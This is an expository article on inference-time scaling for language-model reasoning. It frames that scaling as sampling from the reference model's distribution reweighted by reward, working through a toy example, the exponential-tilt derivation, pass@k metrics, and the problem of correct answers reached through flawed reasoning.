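# Inference-time reasoning as sampling from a reward-weighted posterior

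## Reasoning as a sequence of sampled steps, and how it is scored

A large language model writes by sampling. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the response. When a model works through a mathematics problem before answering, two runs can therefore produce different arguments, one right and one wrong. Inference-time scaling means using extra computation at this stage, with the model's weights fixed, to improve its reasoning, for example by sampling many attempts, scoring them, and abandoning some partway through. Many of these methods can be understood as attempts to sample from the same kind of target distribution, the model's own probabilities reweighted by reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of that field, and *On the Power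 of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) both set up the problem this way.

### The probability of a whole trajectory

A trajectory is one complete chain of reasoning with its final answer. Write $s_0$ for the prompt, $s_1$ to $s_T$ for the steps, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the fixed language model that does the sampling. The probability of the trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

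$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{1:T}\mid s_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t\mid s_0,s_{1:t-1})$$

Each factor depends on everything written so far, so an early step changes the probabilities of all later steps. The trajectory includes the end marker, so a single distribution covers both short and long chains of reasoning.

Trajectory probabilities get very small. Even a fairly predictable text of a thousand tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about $10^{-46}$. The probability of a single trajectory therefore means little by itself, and it is more useful to take the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities or the total over a large set. The most important such total is the success rate, which *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) defines as the probability that the model gives to the set of correct trajectories.

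The smallest possible step is a token, a word or fragment of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token, so one can read the probabilities exactly and reweight all of them. A step can also be a sentence or a line of working; *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) allows either. The formula is the same for longer steps, but the probabilities are harder to obtain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ strings of twenty tokens, so nobody can list the possible next sentences with their probabilities. Zhu and Lu treat the exact probability of a sentence as usually unavailable and assume only that one can draw samples. A method that needs only samples also works for tokens, since a "sentence" may be one token long.

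A toy problem makes all of this concrete. Suppose the model has two ways to start. Step A, which it takes with probability 0.8, is to expand everything by brute force. Step B, with probability 0.2, is a substitution that it seldom tries. After A it reaches the correct answer with probability 0.1, after B with probability 0.6. Lumping together all the different wordings, there are four trajectories:

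| Trajectory | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, then correct | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| A, then wrong | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| B, then correct | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| B, then wrong | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |

The success rate is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20. The model can solve this problem, but it samples the better opening only one time in five, which lowers its success rate.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to score a trajectory is to check its final answer. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known one, or run unit tests on code, and assign a reward of 1 or 0. This is usually called a verifiable reward. Exact matching can reject "one half" when the known answer is "0.5", so some systems have a second model judge whether two answers are equivalent. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checkers, points out that both kinds of checker evaluate only the final answer, so a trajectory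 that reaches the right answer through bad logic gets the full reward. In the toy problem, some of the 0.08 that follows A could come from such trajectories, and the checker could not distinguish them from sound ones.

Nobody can write a unit test for a tactful reply. For such tasks developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$ and takes the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be

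$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

When two responses' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response is chosen about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, it is chosen 88% of the time. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the model's predictions, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own.

Both of these scores require the finished text. A process reward model scores unfinished work, so a sampling method can act before generating the whole trajectory. The term has two different meanings. In the version Lambert describes, the training data label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the label. Lambert adds that such a label concerns the step itself and doesn't necessarily show whether the model is on the right path. *Distributional Process Reward Models*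 (2026) starts from the success probability of a partial trajectory, which is the chance that continuing from there leads to a correct solution.

In the toy problem, brute-force expansion (A) and substitution (B) are both valid moves, so a model that grades validity would pass both. A model that estimates the chance of success would give A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0.6. Only the success estimate is useful for deciding where to allocate computation, and it is the kind of score that matters for sampling. It is also hard to get right, and Murphy notes that process reward models are typically harder to learn than models that score the finished answer.

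### One name for two kinds of goal

Rohatgi and colleagues formally define the sampling task, which they call test-time alignment. For a fixed prompt, they assume that one can sample from the reference model and look up a non-negative weight $\phi$ for any finished trajectory. The task is to sample from the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\phi$.

The goal enters only through $\phi$, so the same name can cover politeness and arithmetic. A preference score $r$ can be negative and has no natural zero, so it is converted to a weight with an exponential, $\phi=\exp(r/\beta)$, where the tilt temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts. With a right-or-wrong checker, the weight is 1 or 0. A procedure that only multiplies by $\phi$ runs the same way in both cases. It can also handle a constraint, such as requiring the output to be valid code, because the constraint also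 returns 1 or 0.

"Alignment" here means only agreement with whatever reward someone supplies, even a bad one, though the word may suggest more. Other work uses the term even more loosely. *SDA* (2025) counts prompt tuning, worked examples in the prompt and self-correction as "inference-time alignment" because they all adjust a model's output without changing its parameters. Those techniques may work well, but they need not have a target distribution to compare their output with.

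### How far apart two distributions are

A method that does aim at a distribution will usually miss by some amount, and two measures of the miss recur in the literature. The easier one to interpret is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. Suppose we change the sampler in the toy problem to start with A and B equally often. The first step now has probabilities (0.5, 0.5) where the model has (0.8, 0.2), so the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. No event's probability can therefore have changed by more than 0.3. The success rate, for instance, rises by 0.15, from 0.20 to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

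The other measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the even split measured against the model, the sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives about 0.19 nats.

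The order can matter. If a sampler always opens with B, its divergence from the model is ln(1/0.2), about 1.61 nats, but the model's divergence from the sampler is infinite because the model sometimes opens with A and the sampler never does. Right-or-wrong rewards create the same situation because they remove wrong answers by giving them a weight of 0.

By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. For the even split, 0.22 is at least 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation distance, but a small total variation distance doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. If a sampler drops an outcome that the model produces once in a thousand draws and keeps the relative odds of the rest unchanged, the total variation distance is 0.001 and the divergence of the model from the sampler is infinite. Zhu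 and Lu use total variation when they prove that a method gets close to its target. The KL divergence is more common in training, as a penalty that keeps a model near the one it started from.

### Token temperature and pass@k

Most systems already expose one dial that changes the sampling distribution, the token sampling temperature $\tau$. It raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales so that the results sum to 1:

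$$p_\tau(i)=\frac{p(i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau=1$ the token probabilities are unchanged. If A and B are single tokens, the probability of A rises from 0.8 to 0.94 at $\tau=0.5$ and falls to 0.67 at $\tau=2$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model always takes its most likely next token, which in the toy problem means A followed by a wrong answer. This temperature is largely unrelated to the tilt temperature $\beta$, because it acts on one token at a time and does not depend on the reward.

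Researchers often report the results of repeated sampling as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct. For a single problem with success rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. The toy problem has a pass@1 of 0.20, a pass@4 of 0.59 and a pass@10 of 0.89. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) discusses a stricter metric, pass^k, which is the chance that all $k$ samples are correct. For four samples of the toy problem, pass^k is 0.0016, so how capable the model appears depends heavily on which metric is reported.

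In practice $p$ is unknown. One might estimate it from a handful of samples and put the estimate into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this gives a biased answer. With two samples and a true success rate of 0.2, the shortcut gives 0.28 on average where the true pass@2 is 0.36. Their remedy is to draw $n\geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

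$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct one. They used 200 samples per problem.

An average success rate can hide large differences between problems. Three of the example programming problems in Chen and colleagues' paper have success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Their average is about 0.36, and a model would almost certainly solve a problem with that success rate within 100 attempts. But the third problem has a pass@100 of only 0.39. More samples help most on problems the model already solves occasionally.

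The best token temperature also depends on $k$. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because varied samples help more when there are many tries. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at $k=32$, arguing that beyond a moderate number, extra attempts mostly give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer.

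Pass@k assumes a perfect judge. Chen and colleagues describe it as picking the best of $k$ samples with the help of an oracle that has the unit tests. Their fine-tuned model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each, and 77.5% with 100 samples and the unit tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, without the tests, the model solved only 44.5%, so its own probabilities were a poor guide to which programs were correct.

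A score for unfinished work can also be used to set the number of samples. *Distributional Process Reward Models* describes a rule that uses the estimated success probability to draw just enough samples for the chance of at least one correct trajectory to reach a chosen level. In the toy problem, reaching 95% takes 14 samples from the bare prompt, 29 from A, and 4 from B.

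## The target distribution: the model's own probabilities reweighted by reward

The target distribution takes the probability that the reference model gives to each trajectory, multiplies it by a weight, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With $s$ as shorthand for the whole trajectory $s_{1:T}$,

$$\pi^*(s\mid s_0)=\frac{\phi(s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid s_0)}{Z(s_0)},\qquad Z(s_0)=\sum_{s}\phi(s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid s_0)$$

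The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the model would write the trajectory unaided. A trajectory that the model would never write also has probability zero under the target, however large its weight. The weight $\phi$ can be any non-negative function of the finished trajectory. The normalizer $Z$ is the average weight of a trajectory drawn from the reference model. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight also doubles $Z$. Each prompt has its own $Z$ (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*), so an easy problem and a hard one have different normalizers even when the same checker scores both.

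### Three forms of the weight

$\phi$ can measure any property someone wants more of. Zhao and colleagues list human preference models, a verifier's prediction that an answer is correct, and an indicator of bad behavior, which is useful in red-teaming, where testers deliberately search for a model's harmful outputs. They illustrate the idea with a model that writes book reviews, where $\phi$ measures how positive the review is. If $\phi$ is a classifier's probability that the review is positive, reweighting multiplies the probability of a review that scores 0.9 by a factor nine times as large as for one that scores 0.1.

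Preference scores usually enter through the exponential form, $\phi=\exp(r/\beta)$.

If a checker gives correct trajectories weight 1 and wrong ones weight 0, the target is the reference model conditioned on success. Wrong trajectories get probability zero, correct ones keep their relative odds, and $Z$ is the reference model's success rate. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the same construction for a dialogue system that must never curse. Text with a curse word gets probability zero, and the probability of all other text is divided by $Z$.

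A checker's output can also go into the exponential form, with $r=1$ for correct and $r=0$ for wrong. Wrong answers then keep a weight of 1 and correct ones get $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7.39 at $\beta=0.5$. In the toy problem, where the model opens with brute force (A) or a substitution (B), the two choices give these targets:

| Trajectory | Reference model | Exponential, β = 0.5 | Conditioned on success |
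|---|---|---|---|
| A, then correct | 0.080 | 0.260 | 0.400 |
| A, then wrong | 0.720 | 0.316 | 0 |
| B, then correct | 0.120 | 0.389 | 0.600 |
| B, then wrong | 0.080 | 0.035 | 0 |

Conditioning on success raises the probability of opening with B from 20% to 60%. Brute force succeeds only 10% of the time, but the model tries it so often that it still accounts for 40% of the correct solutions. The exponential target is milder, opening with B 42% of the time and succeeding about 65% of the time.

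### Two meanings of "reward" and two of β

Some papers use "reward" for the multiplier $\phi$ and others for the exponent $r$. Zhao and colleagues describe both usages. The difference matters when rewards are shifted or scaled. Adding 1 to every reward in the toy problem leaves the target unchanged if the reward is the exponent. If the reward is the multiplier, correct answers now have weight 2 and wrong ones weight 1, so the success rate falls from 1 to 0.33. Doubling every reward leaves the target unchanged if the reward is the multiplier, but sharpens it if the reward is the exponent.

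The symbol $\beta$ is just as easy to misread. Korbak and colleagues divide the reward by $\beta$, so a smaller value means stronger reweighting. Zhao and colleagues multiply the reward by $\beta$, writing $\phi=e^{\beta r}$, which makes the reweighting weaker as $\beta$ shrinks. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) and *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) also multiply. With the toy checker, $\beta=0.5$ gives a success rate of 0.65 if the reward is divided by $\beta$ and 0.29 if it is multiplied.

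### Deriving the exponential form

An exponential may look like an arbitrary way to make a score positive. It is in fact the exact solution of a trade-off. Suppose we may choose any distribution $\mu$ over trajectories, and we want a high expected reward but must pay $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[r(s)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

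Dandapanthula and colleagues give a short proof that the exponential form is the only maximizer. The proof assumes that the set of possible outputs is finite, which is true for text of bounded length.

If $\mu$ gives any probability to a trajectory that the reference model never produces, the divergence is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity, so we can ignore such distributions. For the rest, we write both terms as a single sum:

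$$J(\mu)=\sum_s\mu(s)\left[r(s)-\beta\log\frac{\mu(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\right]$$

Since $r(s)=\beta\log\exp(r(s)/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\mu)=\beta\sum_s\mu(s)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\exp(r(s)/\beta)}{\mu(s)}$$

By the definition of the target, the numerator equals $Z\,\pi^*(s)$. The constant $Z$ comes out of the sum, and what remains is another KL divergence:

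$$J(\mu)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\mu$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\mu = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is $\beta\log Z$.

The last equation also gives the cost of missing the target. Any other distribution falls short of the best value by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh use this shortfall to measure how well a learner samples when it has to discover the reward as it goes. The toy problem shows the trade-off at work, with $r=1$ for correct and $\beta=0.5$:

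| Sampler | Success rate | KL from reference (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Opens with A and B equally often | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.238 |
| Always opens with B | 0.60 | 1.61 | −0.205 |
| Conditioned on success | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.195 |
| Exponential target | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.412 |

Always opening with B and conditioning on success both diverge from the reference model by ln 5, or 1.61 nats, but the first method succeeds 60% of the time and the second always does. Forcing the opening changes only the first step, and the rest of the solution is still sampled from the reference model. Conditioning reweights complete trajectories, including what happens after the opening. At this value of $\beta$, however, conditioning scores slightly worse than the reference model, because it raises the success rate by 0.8 but adds a divergence penalty of just over 0.8. The exponential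 target has a success rate of 0.65, beyond which the penalty would grow faster than the success rate.

The same derivation covers conditioning on success, where $r$ is 0 for correct trajectories and minus infinity for wrong ones, so $\phi$ is 1 and 0 respectively. $J$ is then minus infinity for any distribution that can produce a wrong trajectory, and $-\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model for the others. Conditioning on success is therefore the smallest change to the model, measured by that divergence, that makes it always correct. The divergence is $\ln(1/Z)$, which is 1.61 nats at a success rate of one in five and 6.9 nats at one in a thousand.

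### What β controls

The normalizer cancels when we compare two trajectories $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

When the reward of $a$ is $\beta$ higher than that of $b$, reweighting multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by $e$, about 2.72. If $b$ is a thousand times more likely than $a$ under the reference model, the reward of $a$ must be about $6.9\beta$ higher for the two to be equally likely under the target distribution.

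Only the difference in reward appears in this ratio, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the target. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so the arbitrary zero of Bradley-Terry scores doesn't affect the target either. Multiplying every score by a constant is the same as dividing $\beta$ by it, so a reported $\beta$ is meaningful only if the scale of the reward is known. For example, if a checker returns 100 instead of 1, $\beta=50$ gives the same target that $\beta=0.5$ gave before.

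As $\beta$ varies, the target moves along a path from the reference model to its successful trajectories:

| β | Success rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

When $\beta$ is very large, $r/\beta$ is close to zero for every trajectory, so all the weights are close to 1 and the target is close to the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, even a small lead in reward multiplies a trajectory's odds enormously, and all the probability moves to the highest-scoring trajectories that the reference model can produce. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh prove that if the highest-scoring outputs together have positive probability under the reference model, the limit is the reference model's distribution restricted to those outputs, so tied outputs keep their original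 odds relative to each other. For a right-or-wrong checker, the limit is the reference model conditioned on success.

Without the KL penalty, every distribution over the top-scoring trajectories is equally good, including one that always produces the same correct solution. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite earlier work in which models trained only on reward lost fluency and diversity, in tasks from translation to code generation. They stress that a perfect reward would not prevent it, since maximizing reward alone penalizes any probability on a trajectory that scores below the best.

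A diverse set of answers can be useful even for a mathematics problem that needs only one good answer. Korbak and colleagues make a similar argument about translation and summarization. A full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that use many samples, such as sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer, often beat the single likeliest output. This argument is weaker when a reliable checker is available, because one verified solution is then enough. The stronger reason to stay near the reference model in that case is that the solutions are drawn from its samples, and reaching a target far from it takes a lot of computation.

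### Why direct sampling is intractable

The odds formula is easy to evaluate for two finished trajectories, but drawing a trajectory from the target is much harder. This is because the normalizer is a sum over all possible trajectories, and there are far too many to list.

Estimating $Z$ is often feasible, since it is an average over samples from the reference model. For a checker, one can draw a few hundred solutions and count the correct ones. But this one number is not enough to write with. A language model generates text from left to right, so a sampler has to know the target's probabilities for the first step before the rest exists:

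$$\pi^*(s_1\mid s_0)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_1\mid s_0)\,\frac{\text{average weight }\phi\text{ after }s_1}{Z(s_0)}$$

In the toy problem, conditioning on success gives opening A a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4. The example gives the 0.1, which is the chance of success after A. In a real problem, it is an average over everything the model might write after A, and the sampler needs such an average for each candidate step at each position. This average is the value function, and much of the work on better samplers goes into approximating it. Zhao and colleagues describe the target as non-causal because the right probability for an early token depends on text that comes later.

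Rejection sampling draws exact samples from the target without computing any of this. It draws a complete trajectory from the reference model, accepts it with probability $\phi/\phi_{\max}$, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight, and otherwise starts again. For a right-or-wrong checker, this means sampling until an answer is correct. The average number of attempts per accepted sample is $\phi_{\max}/Z$, which in the toy problem is 5 when conditioning on success and 3.2 with the exponential weight at $\beta=0.5$.

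The number of attempts needed grows quickly with the length of the solution. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, its success rate is about 0.000014, and an exact sample takes about 70,000 attempts on average. Zhu and Lu prove that without a score for unfinished work, the computation a sampler needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Zhao and colleagues note that rejection sampling also requires a known upper limit on the weight, which a checker has by construction but a learned preference score may not.

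### Where the formulation comes from

The formula comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system such as a robot arm at the lowest cost. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) starts from a system's free dynamics, meaning how it moves when nobody steers it. The total cost is the KL divergence of the steered dynamics from the free dynamics, plus a cost for undesirable states. The optimal behavior is the free dynamics multiplied by the exponential of the negative state cost and then normalized, and the lowest achievable total cost is $-\log Z$. Replacing the free dynamics with a language model and the negative state cost with a reward gives $\pi^*$ with $\beta=1$.

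One of Kappen and colleagues' test problems was to move a tower of four blocks to a new position, one block at a time. The optimal solution assigned equal probability to moving the first block left or right, because both led to the goal equally well. Exact computation took about 15 gigabytes of memory to stack four blocks on six positions within 11 moves, so for larger cases they used approximate inference, a set of statistical methods for probability distributions too large to compute exactly. They credit this class of problems to earlier work by Emanuel Todorov.

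Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gathered this line of work into a tutorial and traced it back to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating a system's state could also solve certain control problems. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, a paper from 2020, calls the tutorial a key reference for the field. Levine adds to each time step a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, which stands for "this step was optimal", and sets its probability to the exponential of the reward:

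$$p(\mathcal{O}_t=1\mid \text{state},\text{action})=\exp(r)$$

By Bayes' rule, conditioning on "yes" at every step makes each trajectory's probability proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward. Levine does not use a separate $\beta$, since scaling the reward has the same effect, and assumes for simplicity that all actions are equally likely before conditioning. For a language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the prior probabilities.

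Levine also points out that when the environment is random, conditioning on a good outcome changes the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, as if the agent could count on being lucky. The agent then takes extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. Plain text generation avoids this problem because choosing a token only appends it to the text. The problem returns when a trajectory includes user replies or web search results. The formula would then raise the probability of replies and results that lead to high reward, even though no sampler can control them.

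Korbak and colleagues applied the argument to language models. Developers were already training models on human preferences by maximizing expected reward minus a KL penalty, but they observed that the reason for the penalty was not widely understood. They show that this training is variational inference, which means approximating an intractable distribution by searching a family of tractable ones for the closest. They take the reward to be negative or zero, so that its exponential is a valid probability, and show that the training objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of Levine's "optimal" variable. The identity derived above gives the same result, since $J(\mu)$ never exceeds $\beta\log Z$ and the gap is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Raising the training objective therefore lowers the model's KL divergence from the target.

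From this they separate choosing a target from approximating it, a distinction that underlies the later work on inference-time methods. One way to approximate the target is to train a model, and another is to discard unacceptable samples during generation. A bad result can come from a target that fails to express what people want or from a poor approximation of a good target. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the idea to pretraining, with a model that learns from the start to imitate text conditioned on a preference score.

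Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as $\beta$. They also acknowledge that it did not explain a pattern from earlier experiments, in which expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for $\pi^*$ does yield such a rule when $\beta$ is large and the reweighting is therefore weak. The gain in reward is then approximately $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. In the toy problem at $\beta=2$, the rule predicts a gain of 0.088 and the true gain is 0.092. The rule explains the pattern for small departures from the reference model, provided that training stays close to the optimal trade-off, but does not explain larger ones.

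Zhao and colleagues then drop the link to training. They take as given a target over whole sequences, with any weight $\phi$, and study how to sample from that target and how to measure the quality of the samples. Their experiments cover harmful outputs, reviews with a chosen sentiment, and filling in missing text. Zhu and Lu use the same target for reasoning, where the sequence is the steps of a solution and a preference model or a checker provides the weight.

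## What it means to call the target a posterior

The target distribution has the shape of Bayes' rule: a prior times a likelihood, divided by a normalizer. The reference model supplies the prior. But Bayes' rule also needs an observation, and a reward is only a number attached to a text. The standard fix is to invent an observation. Let $O$ be a yes-or-no variable that stands for "this trajectory succeeded", and make the probability of "yes" proportional to the weight:

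$$P(O=1\mid s)=\frac{\phi(s)}{\phi_{\max}}$$

Dividing by the largest possible weight keeps the value between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(s\mid O=1)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,P(O=1\mid s)}{P(O=1)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\phi(s)}{Z}=\pi^*(s)$$

because $\phi_{\max}$ cancels. This is Levine's "optimal" variable, attached to the whole trajectory instead of to each step. It also has a concrete counterpart in rejection sampling, where $O$ is the random draw that decides whether to keep a trajectory. In the toy problem with $\beta=0.5$, a correct trajectory always gets $O=1$ and a wrong one gets it with probability $e^{-2}$, about 0.14. Overall, $O=1$ occurs 31% of the time, and 65% of those trajectories are correct, which is the success rate of the exponential target.

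The algebra works for any weight with an upper limit, but whether "posterior" means anything more depends on whether $O=1$ can actually happen.

### When success is a real event

With a right-or-wrong checker, the target is a posterior in the ordinary sense, a conditional probability like the probability that a die shows a six given that it shows an even number. The condition $O=1$ means that the checker accepts the answer, which anyone can verify by running the checker.

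A preference score does not correspond to any such event. Korbak and colleagues describe the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward, which nobody observes. They call exponentiating the score the standard way, but not the only way, to turn it into a distribution. The Bradley-Terry model suggests one natural scale, $\beta=1$, at which reweighting multiplies the odds of response $a$ over response $b$ by the odds that a rater would prefer $a$. At $\beta=0.5$, it multiplies them by the square of those odds. The ratings determine the scores but give no reason to prefer either value of $\beta$.

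To interpret $\beta$ in terms of evidence, we would have to measure how reliable the score is. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 9, which corresponds to $\beta=1/\ln 9$, or about 0.46. In the toy problem, this raises the probability of a correct solution from 0.20 to 0.69. Halving $\beta$ would square the factor to 81, which overstates the evidence unless a second, equally reliable and independent checker has also accepted the solution.

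Raters also disagree about preference scores. Korbak and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which pairs of raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, and they argue that such disagreement makes the idea of a true reward problematic. For preferences, then, it is safer to read the target as a specification of what someone wants, even though it is written as a Bayesian posterior.

### Probable, sound and good

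The posterior is a distribution over texts that gives the probability that the model would write a certain text, given that the checker accepts the answer. Even with a perfect checker, this probability doesn't measure whether the text's reasoning is sound or its solution is good.

Training a language model to predict text does not necessarily make it assign higher probability to true text than to false text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compared the probabilities that small models gave to correct and false completions. When the false completions followed a single coherent rule, the models gave the correct one higher probability less than half the time (43.5% to 48.8%, depending on model size). These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones have much more context with which to tell a false rule from a true one.

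*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang et al., 2025) builds the distinction into a simplified mathematical model of reasoning. Each chain of steps has a probability, is valid or invalid for a type of task, and is correct or incorrect for a particular question. In one example, the task is comparing numbers. The common method of reading the digits from left to right correctly finds that 3.9 is larger than 3.11, but only the less common method of doing the arithmetic is correct for a question such as whether 0.8 + 3.1 exceeds 2.11 + 1.0. In the model, a scorer that rates a chain by how often its method succeeds overvalues the common method, even on questions where that method fails.

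Quality varies among correct solutions too. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compared models' written solutions to 382 competition problems, counting a solution as correct only if its final answer was right and a second check found the argument complete. Most of its measures of quality, such as conciseness and how little a proof relies on heavy calculation, correlated only weakly with accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct solutions were on average 3.5 times as wordy as they needed to be, and models that failed a problem often wrote elegant but wrong proofs. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't make correct solutions less wordy, because it leaves their odds relative to one another as they were under the reference model.

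### Right answers from flawed reasoning

The same property keeps lucky solutions in the posterior. Suppose half of the correct solutions that follow opening A in the toy problem are lucky, meaning they reach the right answer through an invalid argument. These lucky solutions have a total probability of 0.04, and all correct solutions together have 0.20. Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of every correct trajectory by the same factor of 5, so lucky solutions make up 20% of the posterior, the same share as among the model's correct samples. They also make up 20% of the correct solutions under the exponential target at every $\beta$. Drawing more samples or sampling more accurately from either target cannot reduce this share.

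The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning can be much larger on hard problems, because sound reasoning gets rarer while guessing stays about as easy. If a model can derive the answer to a four-option question 5% of the time and otherwise guesses, about 83% of its correct answers are guesses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same tendency in models that predate long-form reasoning. Human annotators read the solutions and ignored slips that did not matter. Flawed solutions made up a larger share of correct answers on harder benchmarks, and the gap between answer accuracy and full-solution accuracy persisted as the number of samples grew.

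Estimates of how common such solutions are vary enormously:

- *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, according to an automated metric.
- Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had one language model judge the work of three others and put the share at 20% to 40%. They counted a solution as flawed if any step was logically invalid.
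- *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist problems. When OpenAI's o1 got the final answer right, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time.
- Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 contained an error, or 16%.

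Part of the spread comes from the models, since o1 and the small open models are far behind current ones. But the definition of a flaw matters at least as much. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 errors they found by role. Eight were in reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that did not affect the conclusion. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions, about 1% of the correct ones. One of those questions asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The solution's answer, "lowers", was correct, but the reason it gave was that the amplitude falls, which is the wrong quantity.

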